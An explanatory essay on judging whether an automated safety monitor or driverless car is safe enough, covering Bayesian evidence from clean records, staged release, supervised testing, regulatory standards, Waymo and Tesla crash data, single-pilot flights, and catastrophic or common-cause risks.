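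In one example, a company wants 95% confidence that its car's death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before any road testing, it is 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers.

1. **The worst prior.** This gives a 90% probability to a car exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, and 10% to a car only just worse than human drivers. A much more dangerous car would be less of a problem for the assessor, because a long clean record would soon make it implausible.
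2. **The observation.** The car drives 69 million miles without a death. A car 100 times safer than human drivers would manage this 99.2% of the time, and one at the human rate 47.1% of the time.
3. **The posterior.** The confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is 0.9 × 0.992 / (0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 0.471), or about 95%.

The company therefore needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million, because it began with odds of 9 to 1 that the car was safe enough and only had to roughly double them to reach 19 to 1. If its initial confidence had been 10%, it would have had to multiply the odds by 171. That would take 476 million miles, which is more than the 275 million the simple formula requires.

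The same calculation works for the factory. If the factory is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor misses no more than 0.1% of faults, it needs to see the monitor catch 83 faults in a row to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, or 569 in a row if it is only 10% confident beforehand.

The argument depends largely on where the initial 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car could have a relatively simple safety system, separate from its machine-learning software, that brings it to a safe stop. Engineers could check that system by conventional methods and look at how often similar systems, checked the same way, later proved faulty. Their findings would be reasonable evidence for the 90%, unlike a supplier's enthusiasm, though a figure based on either could be put into the formula. One of the researchers acknowledged in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to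 a system-safety mailing list, that strong claims are still hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

The method also can't support a claim stronger than the initial target. The company in the example could drive a trillion clean miles and still couldn't claim that its car is 200 times safer than human drivers, because its stated belief allows that the car may be exactly 100 times safer.

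All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated that if an assessor doubts this, worst-case confidence first rises as clean results accumulate, then falls, eventually towards zero. It falls because steady conditions can produce long runs of easy cases, so a very long clean record may come from an unreliable system. When the doubt was slight, confidence stayed close to the result for independent trials for much longer before it fell.

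### Releasing in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem for developers of self-driving cars. Only large-scale use can establish how safe a car is, but developers can't justify large-scale use with high confidence until they know how safe the car is. The paper proposes releasing a car when its expected safety is acceptable, and managing the remaining uncertainty through testing, careful engineering, feedback from the road and a good safety culture.

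In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue that commercial aviation solves a similar problem in stages. A successful type of airliner may make 100 million flights or more, while the tests before certification might include 1,000. Those tests can't support a prediction for the aircraft's whole history, but at first a regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a prediction for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

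Their argument relies on some initial confidence that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. If P is the probability of that, and faulty software would fail on a share q of flights, the chance of n flights without a failure is

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n.

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first stays the same. With P at 90%, the chance of never having a failure is therefore at least 90%, however long the aircraft is in service. After a clean record, the chance of getting through the next stage without a failure is higher. If each stage contains as many flights as all the earlier ones together, that chance is at least 97.4% for every possible q. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who started with no opinion, could give only 50%.

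Staged release therefore also uses earlier confidence, and it adds the assumptions that failures will be noticed, that the operator will be willing to stop when they are, and that each stage will resemble the one before. A monitor that has worked well at ten careful factories may do worse at the next hundred if their heaters are older.

Using a monitor in more factories produces evidence faster, but it also produces more accidents. A thousand factories with the same monitor would have 500 faults a year in total, so they would reach 299 in about seven months. At a 1% miss rate, they would also have five fires a year. If factories adopt monitors in stages, they find out that a monitor is bad while few of them depend on it. The first stage can also be one where a failure does little damage. Our factory might start by leaving only small batches unattended, in a building with nothing else to burn.

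### A clean record with someone watching

Another way to limit the damage is to keep a watcher beside the monitor while evidence accumulates, as developers of driverless cars do with test drivers. The resulting record shows how well the monitor and the watcher perform together. A fault leads to a fire only if both miss it, which happens with probability m(1 − d), where m is the probability that the monitor misses the fault and d is the probability that the watcher catches a fault the monitor has missed.

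If 299 faults pass without a fire, the factory can conclude that m(1 − d) is below 1%. If the watcher catches 80% of the faults the monitor misses (d = 0.8), the monitor's own miss rate could still be as high as 5%, and fires would become five times as common when she left. If she catches only 5% of them (d = 0.05), the monitor's miss rate could be no higher than about 1.05%. A supervised record is therefore most misleading about the monitor when the watcher catches most of its misses.

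The factory can work out the monitor's own miss rate only if it records what the monitor did before anybody intervened, or would have done if nobody had. Kalra and Paddock mention that developers of driverless cars analyse each takeover afterwards to work out what the car would have done by itself. Suppose 100 faults occur at the factory with a watcher present. The monitor alarms in time for 95, the watcher cuts the power before any alarm for four, and one becomes a fire. The supervised record shows one failure in 100, but the monitor's own miss rate is between 1% and 5%, depending on how many of the other four it would have caught in time.

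The calculation should include those four because they probably contain a larger share of misses than the rest, since a watcher is most likely to act first when the monitor is slow. Counting them all as misses gives a safe upper limit. To get a more precise estimate, the factory could replay the sensor readings up to the moment when she cut the power, simulate the next few minutes, and see whether the monitor alarms before the ten minutes are up.

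Salako and Muhammad set out how to keep such a log for a monitor that can overrule a driverless car's planned movement. The log contains every decision, the information the monitor had at the time and the software version. An assessor then decides what the right answer was, using a rule that was fixed in advance and doesn't use the monitor's own score. If nobody intervened, the assessor can look at what happened next. If the monitor braked, a safe outcome doesn't show that the braking was necessary, so the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The reconstruction depends on a model of the car and other road users, and the model may be wrong.

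The log also has to record misses and false alarms separately. Salako and Muhammad's illustration has two errors of each kind in 50,000 decisions, an overall error rate of 0.008%. In the factory, 50,000 runs would contain only about 25 faults, so two misses would be a miss rate of about 8%. If the log recorded only "four errors", there could have been anywhere from zero to four misses, so the miss rate could be as high as about 16%.

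They found that such vague logs can make even a deliberately cautious analysis too optimistic. In one of their examples, a monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of error it was needs about 10 trillion more clean decisions to regain confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor who knows only that an error occurred. When the kind of error is unknown, they recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the worst result.

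### After an update or a move

A monitor's record applies to a particular version in a particular setting. Salako and Muhammad state that their results hold only between significant software updates or changes in the environment. If the factory's supplier updates the monitor every three months, each version handles 250 runs, and on average only one fault occurs for every eight versions. The factory would then never learn much from real faults about the version it was using.

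*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers how much old evidence should count after a system's operating conditions change, since discarding it all would be wasteful and treating it as if nothing had changed would be risky. Its example is a driverless car that has operated in one city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. Dangerous conditions made up 14% of situations in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones. On that basis, the paper assumes 90% confidence that the car will be no more likely to fail in the warmer months than in the colder ones. It also assumes, for each period, 80% initial confidence that the car fails in no more than one situation in 10,000.

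They then calculated the worst-case confidence that the summer failure rate was below one in 1,000. With 200 clean summer situations and no winter record, that confidence was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raised it to 89.9%, about as much as adding 120 clean summer situations would. Beyond a certain point, more winter evidence made little difference because it couldn't remove the doubt about whether the failure rate was no higher in summer than in winter. They leave software updates to future work.

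Zhao and colleagues' earlier method covers updates too, and shows how expensive a small doubt can be. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles from the earlier example, and the company wants to make the same claim about a new version. These are the additional clean miles that the new version needs:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles |
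|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch, because the company started with 90% confidence that the old version was 100 times safer than human drivers. Its only starting belief about the new version is 80% confidence that it is no worse than the old one. If the company could independently justify the original 90% confidence for the new version, it would do better to start again.

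Confidence that an update has not made a system worse can be hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and they cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

Planted faults are more useful here than a long operating record, because the factory can rerun them on every version of the monitor. If the monitor accepts recorded sensor data, 299 tests might take an afternoon. The factory should hide some of the faults from the supplier and replace them from time to time. Once the supplier has adjusted the monitor to catch a particular set of faults, a perfect score on that set is weak evidence that it will catch others.

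## Whether matching a human is the right standard

Suppose the factory has established that its monitor misses 1% of faults. The factory still has to decide whether that rate is low enough to leave the heater unattended. Regulators use several standards for such decisions.

The most lenient standard requires only that a machine be as safe as the average person doing the same job. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, considered this standard for driverless cars, according to the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated Vehicles* (2026). Parliament set a higher one in *Statement of safety principles* (2024), a section of the Automated Vehicles Act, which requires ministers to aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The average driver is less safe than that, because the average includes people who are drunk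 or distracted.

Regulators can also compare a new arrangement with the supervised system it would replace, as the European aviation regulator does when manufacturers propose smaller cockpit crews.

Two other standards don't refer to human performance. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) suggests that no member of the public should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by somebody else's hazardous activity. Below that limit, British employers must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

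These standards lead to different conclusions about the factory. Suppose an attentive person would miss 5% of faults and an average person would miss 20%. Suppose also that the factory's current watcher catches 80% of the faults the monitor misses, and that a fire would have a 1 in 20 chance of killing the nearest neighbour.

| Standard | Highest miss rate allowed | Is a 1% monitor good enough alone? |
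|---|---|---|
| Average person | 20% | Yes |
| Attentive person | 5% | Yes |
| Present supervised system | 0.2% | No |
| Neighbour's risk below 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.4% | No |
| As low as reasonably practicable | No fixed figure | Only if no worthwhile precaution remains |

The last row depends on what else the factory could buy. If a fire costs $2 million, including the harm to people, a second sensor that halved the misses would save $5,000 a year. If the sensor costs $3,000 a year, the factory should install it. A watcher would save $8,000 a year but cost $150,000, so the factory could probably refuse to pay for one. However, the second sensor would reduce the miss rate only to 0.5%, which leaves the neighbour's risk above HSE's limit. The factory can't use cost to justify a risk above that limit, so it would have to reduce the risk further, such as by moving the heater.

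Comparing a monitor with the present system oddly sets a stricter standard for careful factories than for careless ones. A factory that has always paid for a watcher would need a monitor that misses no more than 0.2% of faults, while a factory with one inattentive person and no monitor could install a much worse one. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop things getting worse, but it gives people living near the careless factory much less protection.

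A different problem with the "careful and competent" standard is that nobody has measured how often such drivers crash. The Department for Transport therefore proposes to judge cars mainly by their behaviour, such as whether they anticipate hazards and obey traffic rules. It decided against a numerical target because small trials wouldn't produce enough data and collision figures arrive only after a car is on the road. It also decided against requiring cars to be better than careful drivers, because it expected this to delay their introduction and the reduction in deaths they might bring. But a car can drive very well in a test of its behaviour and still have a rare fault.

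### Waymo and the average driver

Waymo runs driverless taxis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the taxis' crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same cities. The study is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers.

A simple comparison would be unfair to Waymo, because driverless-car companies had to report much smaller incidents than ordinary drivers do. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. People, on the other hand, leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues dealt with this in three steps:

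1. They reduced 1,692 federal reports from all companies to 977 separate incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, with a person driving, or without a real crash, along with two that had no usable description. That left 736.
2. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. They counted every "maybe" as a crash.
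3. They compared these with police-reported crashes by human drivers, leaving out interstates and freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
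| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo drove about 50 million of these miles. It divided them among the cities differently than human drivers did, but this barely affects the comparison. If human drivers had divided their miles as Waymo did, Waymo's rate would still have been 67% lower than theirs.

The second step matters much more. Before it, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents, or 7.4 per million miles, which would have looked far worse than the human rate. The researchers dismissed 308 of these. Their judgements were subjective, but about 139 of the dismissals would have to be wrong to eliminate Waymo's advantage. As a check, they searched the dismissed crashes from all companies for signs of police involvement and found them in 16%. If 16% of Waymo's 308 had belonged in the count, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million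 miles, still 44% below the human rate.

Waymo supplied the mileage itself, and no national rule requires companies to report it. But Waymo's crash rate would exceed the human one only if the true distance were less than 16 million miles, instead of the 50 million it reported.

Differences between roads are harder to rule out. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, so its cars may have spent more time on slow streets. The human figures also cover whole urban areas, so those for San Francisco include Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars didn't go. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage broken down by speed limit, so they couldn't adjust for these differences.

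The Austin result is almost uninformative because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there without a driver. It had two crashes, and the human rate predicts 1.9. The result for deaths has a similar problem, since Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the study but the human rate predicts only about one over the same distance.

Waymo's own figures cover much more driving: 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58. In Austin, after 21 million miles, it reports 84% fewer crashes with injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, which didn't appear to be at fault in any of them.

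The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the estimate of the human injury-crash rate. Waymo adds an allowance for injury crashes that people don't report and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues made no such adjustments and found a human rate of 1.27 for the wider urban area. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its estimate of the human rate but only 47% lower than theirs. The 47% comparison is too harsh on Waymo, since the 0.67 includes minor injuries that ordinary drivers might never have reported. Still, it shows that the 90% figure is less certain than the finding that Waymo's rate is lower.

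None of this directly measures how Waymo compares with a careful driver. To match Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study, a careful driver would have to crash less than a third as often as the average one. Some people may do that, but even careful drivers get hit by others. Teoh and colleagues thought Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes, and they had no comparable figure for careful drivers.

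Even with a lower crash rate per mile, driverless taxis could also increase the total number of crashes by adding traffic as they drive around between customers. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. At the rates in the study, driverless taxis would have to drive more than three times the distance they replaced before total crashes increased.

### Tesla's record in Austin

Tesla opened its Austin taxi service in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could intervene. Tesla calls this person a safety monitor, though the job is a watcher's. Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* lists nine crashes between July and November, drawn from federal reports.

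Estimates of the distance Tesla's robotaxis have driven vary. Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* gives roughly 500,000 miles, which would mean 18 crashes per million. Fortune (2026) gives about 700,000 paid miles through November, or 13 crashes per million. Fortune also counts 14 crashes by mid-January, over an estimated 800,000 miles.

Jacobs compares Tesla's record with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, and concludes that Tesla's cars crashed nearly ten times as often. The comparison, which the IIHS researchers avoided, is unfair because Tesla's nine reports include incidents that a person might not report, such as a collision with an animal and one with a stationary object in a parking lot. If only 22% of the nine were serious enough for a person to report, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla would have had about two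 such crashes, or three to four per million miles, which is close to the human rate of two. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because a change in federal rules in June 2025 removed many of the smallest incidents. There are too few crashes to tell whether Tesla's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

The comparison with Waymo is somewhat more informative. Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 incidents per million miles before any screening, under rules that required companies to report more. Tesla's cars had 13 to 18 per million miles with a watcher aboard, and the watchers may have prevented more. But the services operated in different places, and nine crashes is a small sample.

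Human help can also cause crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that two crashes happened while someone was driving the car remotely, based on crash descriptions that Tesla originally withheld from the public. In one, the watcher in the car had asked for help, and the remote driver drove the car over a curb and into a metal fence.

Tesla began running cars without the watchers in January 2026 and later extended the arrangement to Dallas and Houston, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a vendor's blog post. The most recent federal reports, described by the enthusiast site EVwire in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026), list two crashes involving unsupervised cars between mid-June and mid-July. In both, another driver hit a stationary Tesla and nobody was hurt. That is encouraging,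 but calculating a crash rate would require the mileage. Tesla may have had better evidence of its own, but when it began removing the watchers, the public data didn't show that its cars met any of the human standards.

### A better average with a worse record on one kind of event

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district counted at least 19 times that a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus, and a video showed another Waymo car doing so in Atlanta. Nobody was hurt. Waymo installed a software update in November, but the school district reported further cases afterwards. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars, with that update as the remedy.

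A crash rate doesn't include these events, because there were no crashes. Waymo could pass a test based on average crashes while repeatedly doing something that a careful driver wouldn't do. The British draft principles would cover the problem in two ways, since they require cars to obey traffic laws and not to disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. The reasonably-practicable standard would probably require a fix too, because a software update costs little and could save a child's life.

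A lower overall crash rate can hide an increase in one kind of crash. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, two of them involving children at school buses. If driverless cars had six such crashes and 30 others over the same distance, they would have 64% fewer crashes overall but three times as many involving children at school buses. Parents would have good reason to object, even if the cars made their children safer everywhere else.

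Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, so Waymo's count of 19 shows a fault worth fixing but doesn't establish that its cars are worse than human drivers. That comparison requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered a stopped bus, and how often each failed to stop.

A rule that a machine must be at least as good as people at everything would also be impractical. Crashes can be divided up in countless ways, and some categories will look bad by chance. If a car were exactly as safe as people in each of 20 categories, and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly finding it worse, the chance of at least one false result would be 64%. This may have happened in the IIHS study, where Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate. That figure was based on three crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to nearly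 four times as high. Waymo's own later figures show nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

Regulators can reduce this problem by choosing the important categories in advance and testing them directly. A tester can park a school bus at the roadside with its lights flashing and stop sign out, and see whether the car stops. Like the factory's planted faults, such tests cover only hazards somebody has thought of, so regulators also need reports of strange behaviour that caused no damage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) mentions a separate recall of almost 3,900 Waymo cars for driving into freeway construction zones.

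### One pilot at the controls

Large airliners fly with at least two pilots, and long flights carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed flying long routes with only two pilots, one of whom could sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, studied this for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA. They wanted to know whether it would be as safe as the present system, in which two pilots normally fly together. They concluded that it is not currently possible to demonstrate this, for several reasons:

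- **A pilot who collapses.** In an earlier simulation study, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. A colleague can see someone sweating or behaving oddly and ask what is wrong, while current sensors are less accurate. Software that looks for illogical commands might notice nothing for a long time, because a cruising aircraft often needs no commands.
- **A pilot who has just woken up.** Earlier research suggests that grogginess can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. The project's own simulator experiment found no effect on how crews performed, but it had few participants.
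- **A mistake nobody checks.** In another simulator experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected this only when the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.
- **A pilot who needs the toilet.** Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, and the periods alone would last two to two and a half hours.

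These findings don't show that flying with one pilot would be less safe overall. Manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the researchers couldn't assess whether those systems would make up for the missing pilot. EASA put the burden of proof on those proposing the change. Airlines already allow one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, but under the proposal a pilot would fly alone for about three times as long.

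The choice of standard made a large difference. The proposal would leave a trained pilot in charge of a highly automated aircraft, so it would easily pass a test against the average pilot flying alone. It failed against the present system, which includes a second person who notices things that the first pilot and the automation miss. Rutten and colleagues also expected new equipment and training to cost money, and they expected no economic gain unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

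The pilots' federation IFALPA goes further, arguing that automation can't make up for the loss of the second pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, and "can't" is a stronger claim than the study supports. EASA now wants to develop the new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots first, and to consider smaller crews only if it proves useful there. That would produce evidence without removing the second pilot, if airlines record what the equipment detects by itself.

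### Releasing a machine that is only slightly better

The usual argument for a low standard is that people die while we wait for a better system. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

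Suppose a region has 1,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars would take over a fifth of the driving. Cars that were 10% safer than human drivers would save 20 lives a year, so waiting five years for cars that were 90% safer would mean 100 more deaths in the meantime. Early release might also speed up the improvement, because developers would learn from more driving.

The argument assumes that somebody can detect a 10% improvement in a car's safety, which is much harder than detecting a 68% improvement. Distinguishing a 10% advantage from none would take roughly 100 million miles of driving even for ordinary police-reported crashes, and far more for deaths. A developer who releases a car because it is estimated to be slightly safer may well be increasing the risk slightly.

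Some people object that other road users never agreed to share the street with driverless cars. But cyclists never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either, so a lack of consent can't by itself favour the human. The objection is stronger if driverless cars shift risk from one group to another. If they prevented 120 deaths among people in cars and caused 100 among pedestrians, total deaths would fall by 20, but pedestrians would be much worse off. The Department for Transport rejects that kind of trade-off because it wants road safety to improve overall, but not at the expense of any group.

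A separate difficulty is whom to hold responsible when a driverless car breaks the law. Police can fine a driver who passes a stopped school bus, and a court can ban her from driving. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that driverless cars have broken traffic rules without penalty, though California is about to change this. Without penalties, a company has less reason to prevent such offences. Legislators can address this by deciding in advance who pays for a crash and who can withdraw a car from service. Once those rules exist, concerns about responsibility aren't a reason to keep a safer car off the road.

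Public tolerance of driverless-car crashes could change the calculation of lives saved. Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of American state road-safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting deaths caused by human drivers. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying we should judge the cars on millions of miles of data, not on a single viral video. He is right about crash rates, but a single video can reveal a kind of failure that crash rates miss, as one did with the school buses.

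Developers also have to consider how the public actually reacts to crashes. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from General Motors' Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Suppose that a scandal over the early cars in the example region kept the much safer version off the road for a year after it was ready. The delay would result in 180 additional deaths, more than the 100 prevented by five years of early release. Unless such a scandal is unlikely, a developer concerned only with saving lives could reasonably wait for a larger margin than 10%.

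## Losses that an average hides

The factory's monitor misses 1% of faults, and one run in 2,000 has a fault, so on average 5 runs in a million end in a fire. The expected-cost rule uses only that average, but outcomes with the same average can differ greatly depending on who bears the losses and whether they happen together.

One factory does 20,000 runs in 20 years. The chance that none of them ends in a fire is (1 − 0.000005)^20,000, or 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of at least one. If 1,000 factories use the same kind of monitor, they will do 20 million runs in that time and have about 100 fires. About 905 will have no fire, and their owners may conclude that the monitor never fails.

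An individual owner will therefore probably never have a fire, while the supplier and the regulator can be almost certain that some fires will occur. That doesn't by itself make unattended operation a mistake. Watching all 20 million runs would cost $3 billion and prevent about 80 fires if the watchers caught 80% of the monitors' misses. That is $37.5 million per fire prevented, the same as for one factory, because costs and benefits both grow in proportion to the number of runs. The average is a poor guide when losses can't just be added together, for instance when one of them is too large for its owner to survive.

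### Losses that end the business

Suppose the factory is worth $20 million and has no insurance, and any fire would bankrupt it. These are its chances of a fire over 20 years:

| Arrangement | Share of faults that become fires | Chance of a fire in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% | 86% |
| Monitor alone | 1% | 9.5% |
| Monitor and watcher, d = 0.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Adding a watcher to the monitor reduces the chance of bankruptcy by 7.5 percentage points. This is worth $1.5 million on average to the owner, but her wages are $3 million, so the owner should do without her if expected cost is all that matters. An owner whose family has all its wealth in the factory might reasonably pay for her anyway, if bankruptcy would be more than twice as bad for them as the $20 million figure implies.

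Insurance can make the average a good guide again. If each fire costs $2 million, an insurer covering all 1,000 factories would pay out about $200 million in 20 years, or $10 a run. Each owner could pay a regular premium instead of facing a small chance of ruin. However, insurance can't make up for a neighbour's death in a fire, and the insurer can go bankrupt if many fires happen at once.

A simple rule is to cap the probability of ruin. If the owner accepts no more than a 1% chance of bankruptcy in 20 years, at most 0.1% of faults may become fires. None of the three arrangements in the table meets that cap. The main objection to a cap is that it considers only whether a risk is above or below the limit. It would forbid a 1.1% risk however valuable the product, and permit a 0.9% risk that the owner could halve for a few dollars. The rule also depends on who applies it, because if each of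 1,000 owners just meets the cap, about ten will still have a fire in 20 years.

A stricter rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever its probability. The worst outcome with the watcher present is still a fire, and she might be hurt in it, so this rule doesn't favour keeping her. It would favour switching off the heater, unless someone could think of a worse outcome of doing that. If the factory makes a medicine, for example, patients might die without it. A rule that ignores probabilities therefore makes the decision depend on which disasters people can imagine. Risk analysts face a milder version of this problem even when they consider probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, a large enough claimed disaster could prohibit almost anything.

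The worst-case rule is more sensible when applied to an uncertain miss rate than to a single night. After ten catches out of ten, the factory can't rule out a miss rate as high as 25.9%. At that rate, if a fire costs $2 million, the monitor alone would cost $259 a run, compared with $202 for the monitor and a good watcher, so the cautious choice is to keep the watcher. That choice depends on which miss rates the factory considers plausible.

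For accidents that could kill many people, regulators often use limits that tighten as the number of possible deaths rises. In the general form given in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, the probability of an accident with more than n deaths must stay below C / n^α, where C sets how strict the limit is and α sets how quickly it tightens. If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. If α is 2, it must be 100 times rarer. The faster tightening reflects the public's stronger reaction to 1,000 deaths in one explosion than to 1,000 deaths in separate traffic accidents. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, such limits are the most widely used criteria where authorities explicitly consider risk in decisions about dams.

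Suppose the yearly risk of an accident that kills ten or more people must not exceed 1 in 100,000, and a fire at the factory would have a 1 in 20 chance of killing that many. With the monitor alone, the factory has one fire in 200 years, so the risk would be 25 times the limit. Adding the watcher who catches 80% of the monitor's misses would still leave the risk at five times the limit.

Evans and Verlander (1997) object in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. To see how, suppose the limit for one or more deaths is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the limit for ten or more is 1 in 100,000.

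| | Accidents killing ten, per 100,000 years | Accidents killing one, per 100,000 years | Average deaths per 100,000 years | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 1.1 | 0 | 11 | No |
| Plant B | 0.9 | 90 | 99 | Yes |

Plant B is acceptable under the limits but Plant A isn't, although B causes nine times as many deaths on average and is only slightly less likely to kill ten people at once. This is because the limits apply to each size of accident separately, not to the total harm. Merging two acceptable plants into one company could also break a company-wide limit, although nobody's risk would have changed.

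Each of these rules can forbid the process whether or not someone watches it. If no chance of a catastrophic fire were acceptable, the factory couldn't run the heater even with a watcher, because about 20 of the 100 fires across 1,000 factories would still happen. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* notes that removing all risk is nearly always impractical, and often impossible, so somebody has to decide when to stop reducing it. *Risk is more than just a number* (Health Council of the Netherlands, 1996) points out that money spent on reducing one risk is no longer available for other needs, which can create new risks.

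An aversion to large losses therefore has to be limited, and it can then be included in the calculation as a heavier weight on the loss. Evans and Verlander prefer this kind of approach, which minimises the average harm from accidents and measures harm by how bad each accident would be. If the possible loss is a $200 million fire and a watcher would catch only 5% of the monitor's misses, she prevents $50 of expected loss a run and costs $150. Keeping her makes sense only to someone who considers the fire more than three times as bad as its cost in money. Other people can argue with a stated weight more easily than with a general appeal to caution.

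Someone who rejects averages can still use expected cost as a minimum. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss, whether or not one gives extra weight to large losses. If expected cost justifies a human watcher, aversion to disaster strengthens the case, and if it doesn't, that aversion may still justify one.

### When one cause defeats the monitor

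In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause makes several safeguards, or several copies of one system, fail at the same time. At the factory, a power surge might jam the heater's switch in the "on" position and burn out the monitor. Suppose this happens in 10% of faults. The monitor misses all of those and 1% of the rest, so its miss rate is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 1%, or 10.9%. Fires then happen about once every 18 years instead of once every 200.

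Surges disable the monitor on only one night in 20,000, so ordinary checks would hardly ever reveal the problem. In the earlier example, an undetected outage on 1% of nights raised the miss rate by about one percentage point because it happened at random. Outages caused by surges are 200 times rarer but add ten times as much to the miss rate, because they always happen on nights when there is a fault to catch. Planting faults wouldn't reveal the problem either if the tester loosened sensors while the monitor's power supply was working normally.

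At this miss rate, a watcher who caught 80% of the misses would be worth paying for once a fire cost more than $3.4 million, instead of $37.5 million. She might catch more than 80%, because a dead screen is easier to notice than a subtle fault, or far fewer if the surge put out the lights.

Common causes can also connect factories that have nothing else to do with one another. Consider two ways in which 1,000 monitors could produce an average of five fires a year:

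- **Separate causes.** Each monitor misses 1% of its own faults. The factories have about five fires a year between them, and more than ten only about once in 70 years.
- **A shared flaw.** The monitors catch every ordinary fault. But once in 40 years, on average, a disturbance in the electricity grid causes a fault at 200 factories on the same night, and none of the monitors can detect it.

The expected number of fires over 20 years is 100 in both cases, but with the shared flaw there is a 61% chance of no fires and a 39% chance of 200 or more. An insurer that could easily pay for five fires a year might not be able to pay $400 million for the fires of a single night. The average loss per fire would probably rise too, since no fire brigade can attend 200 fires at once.

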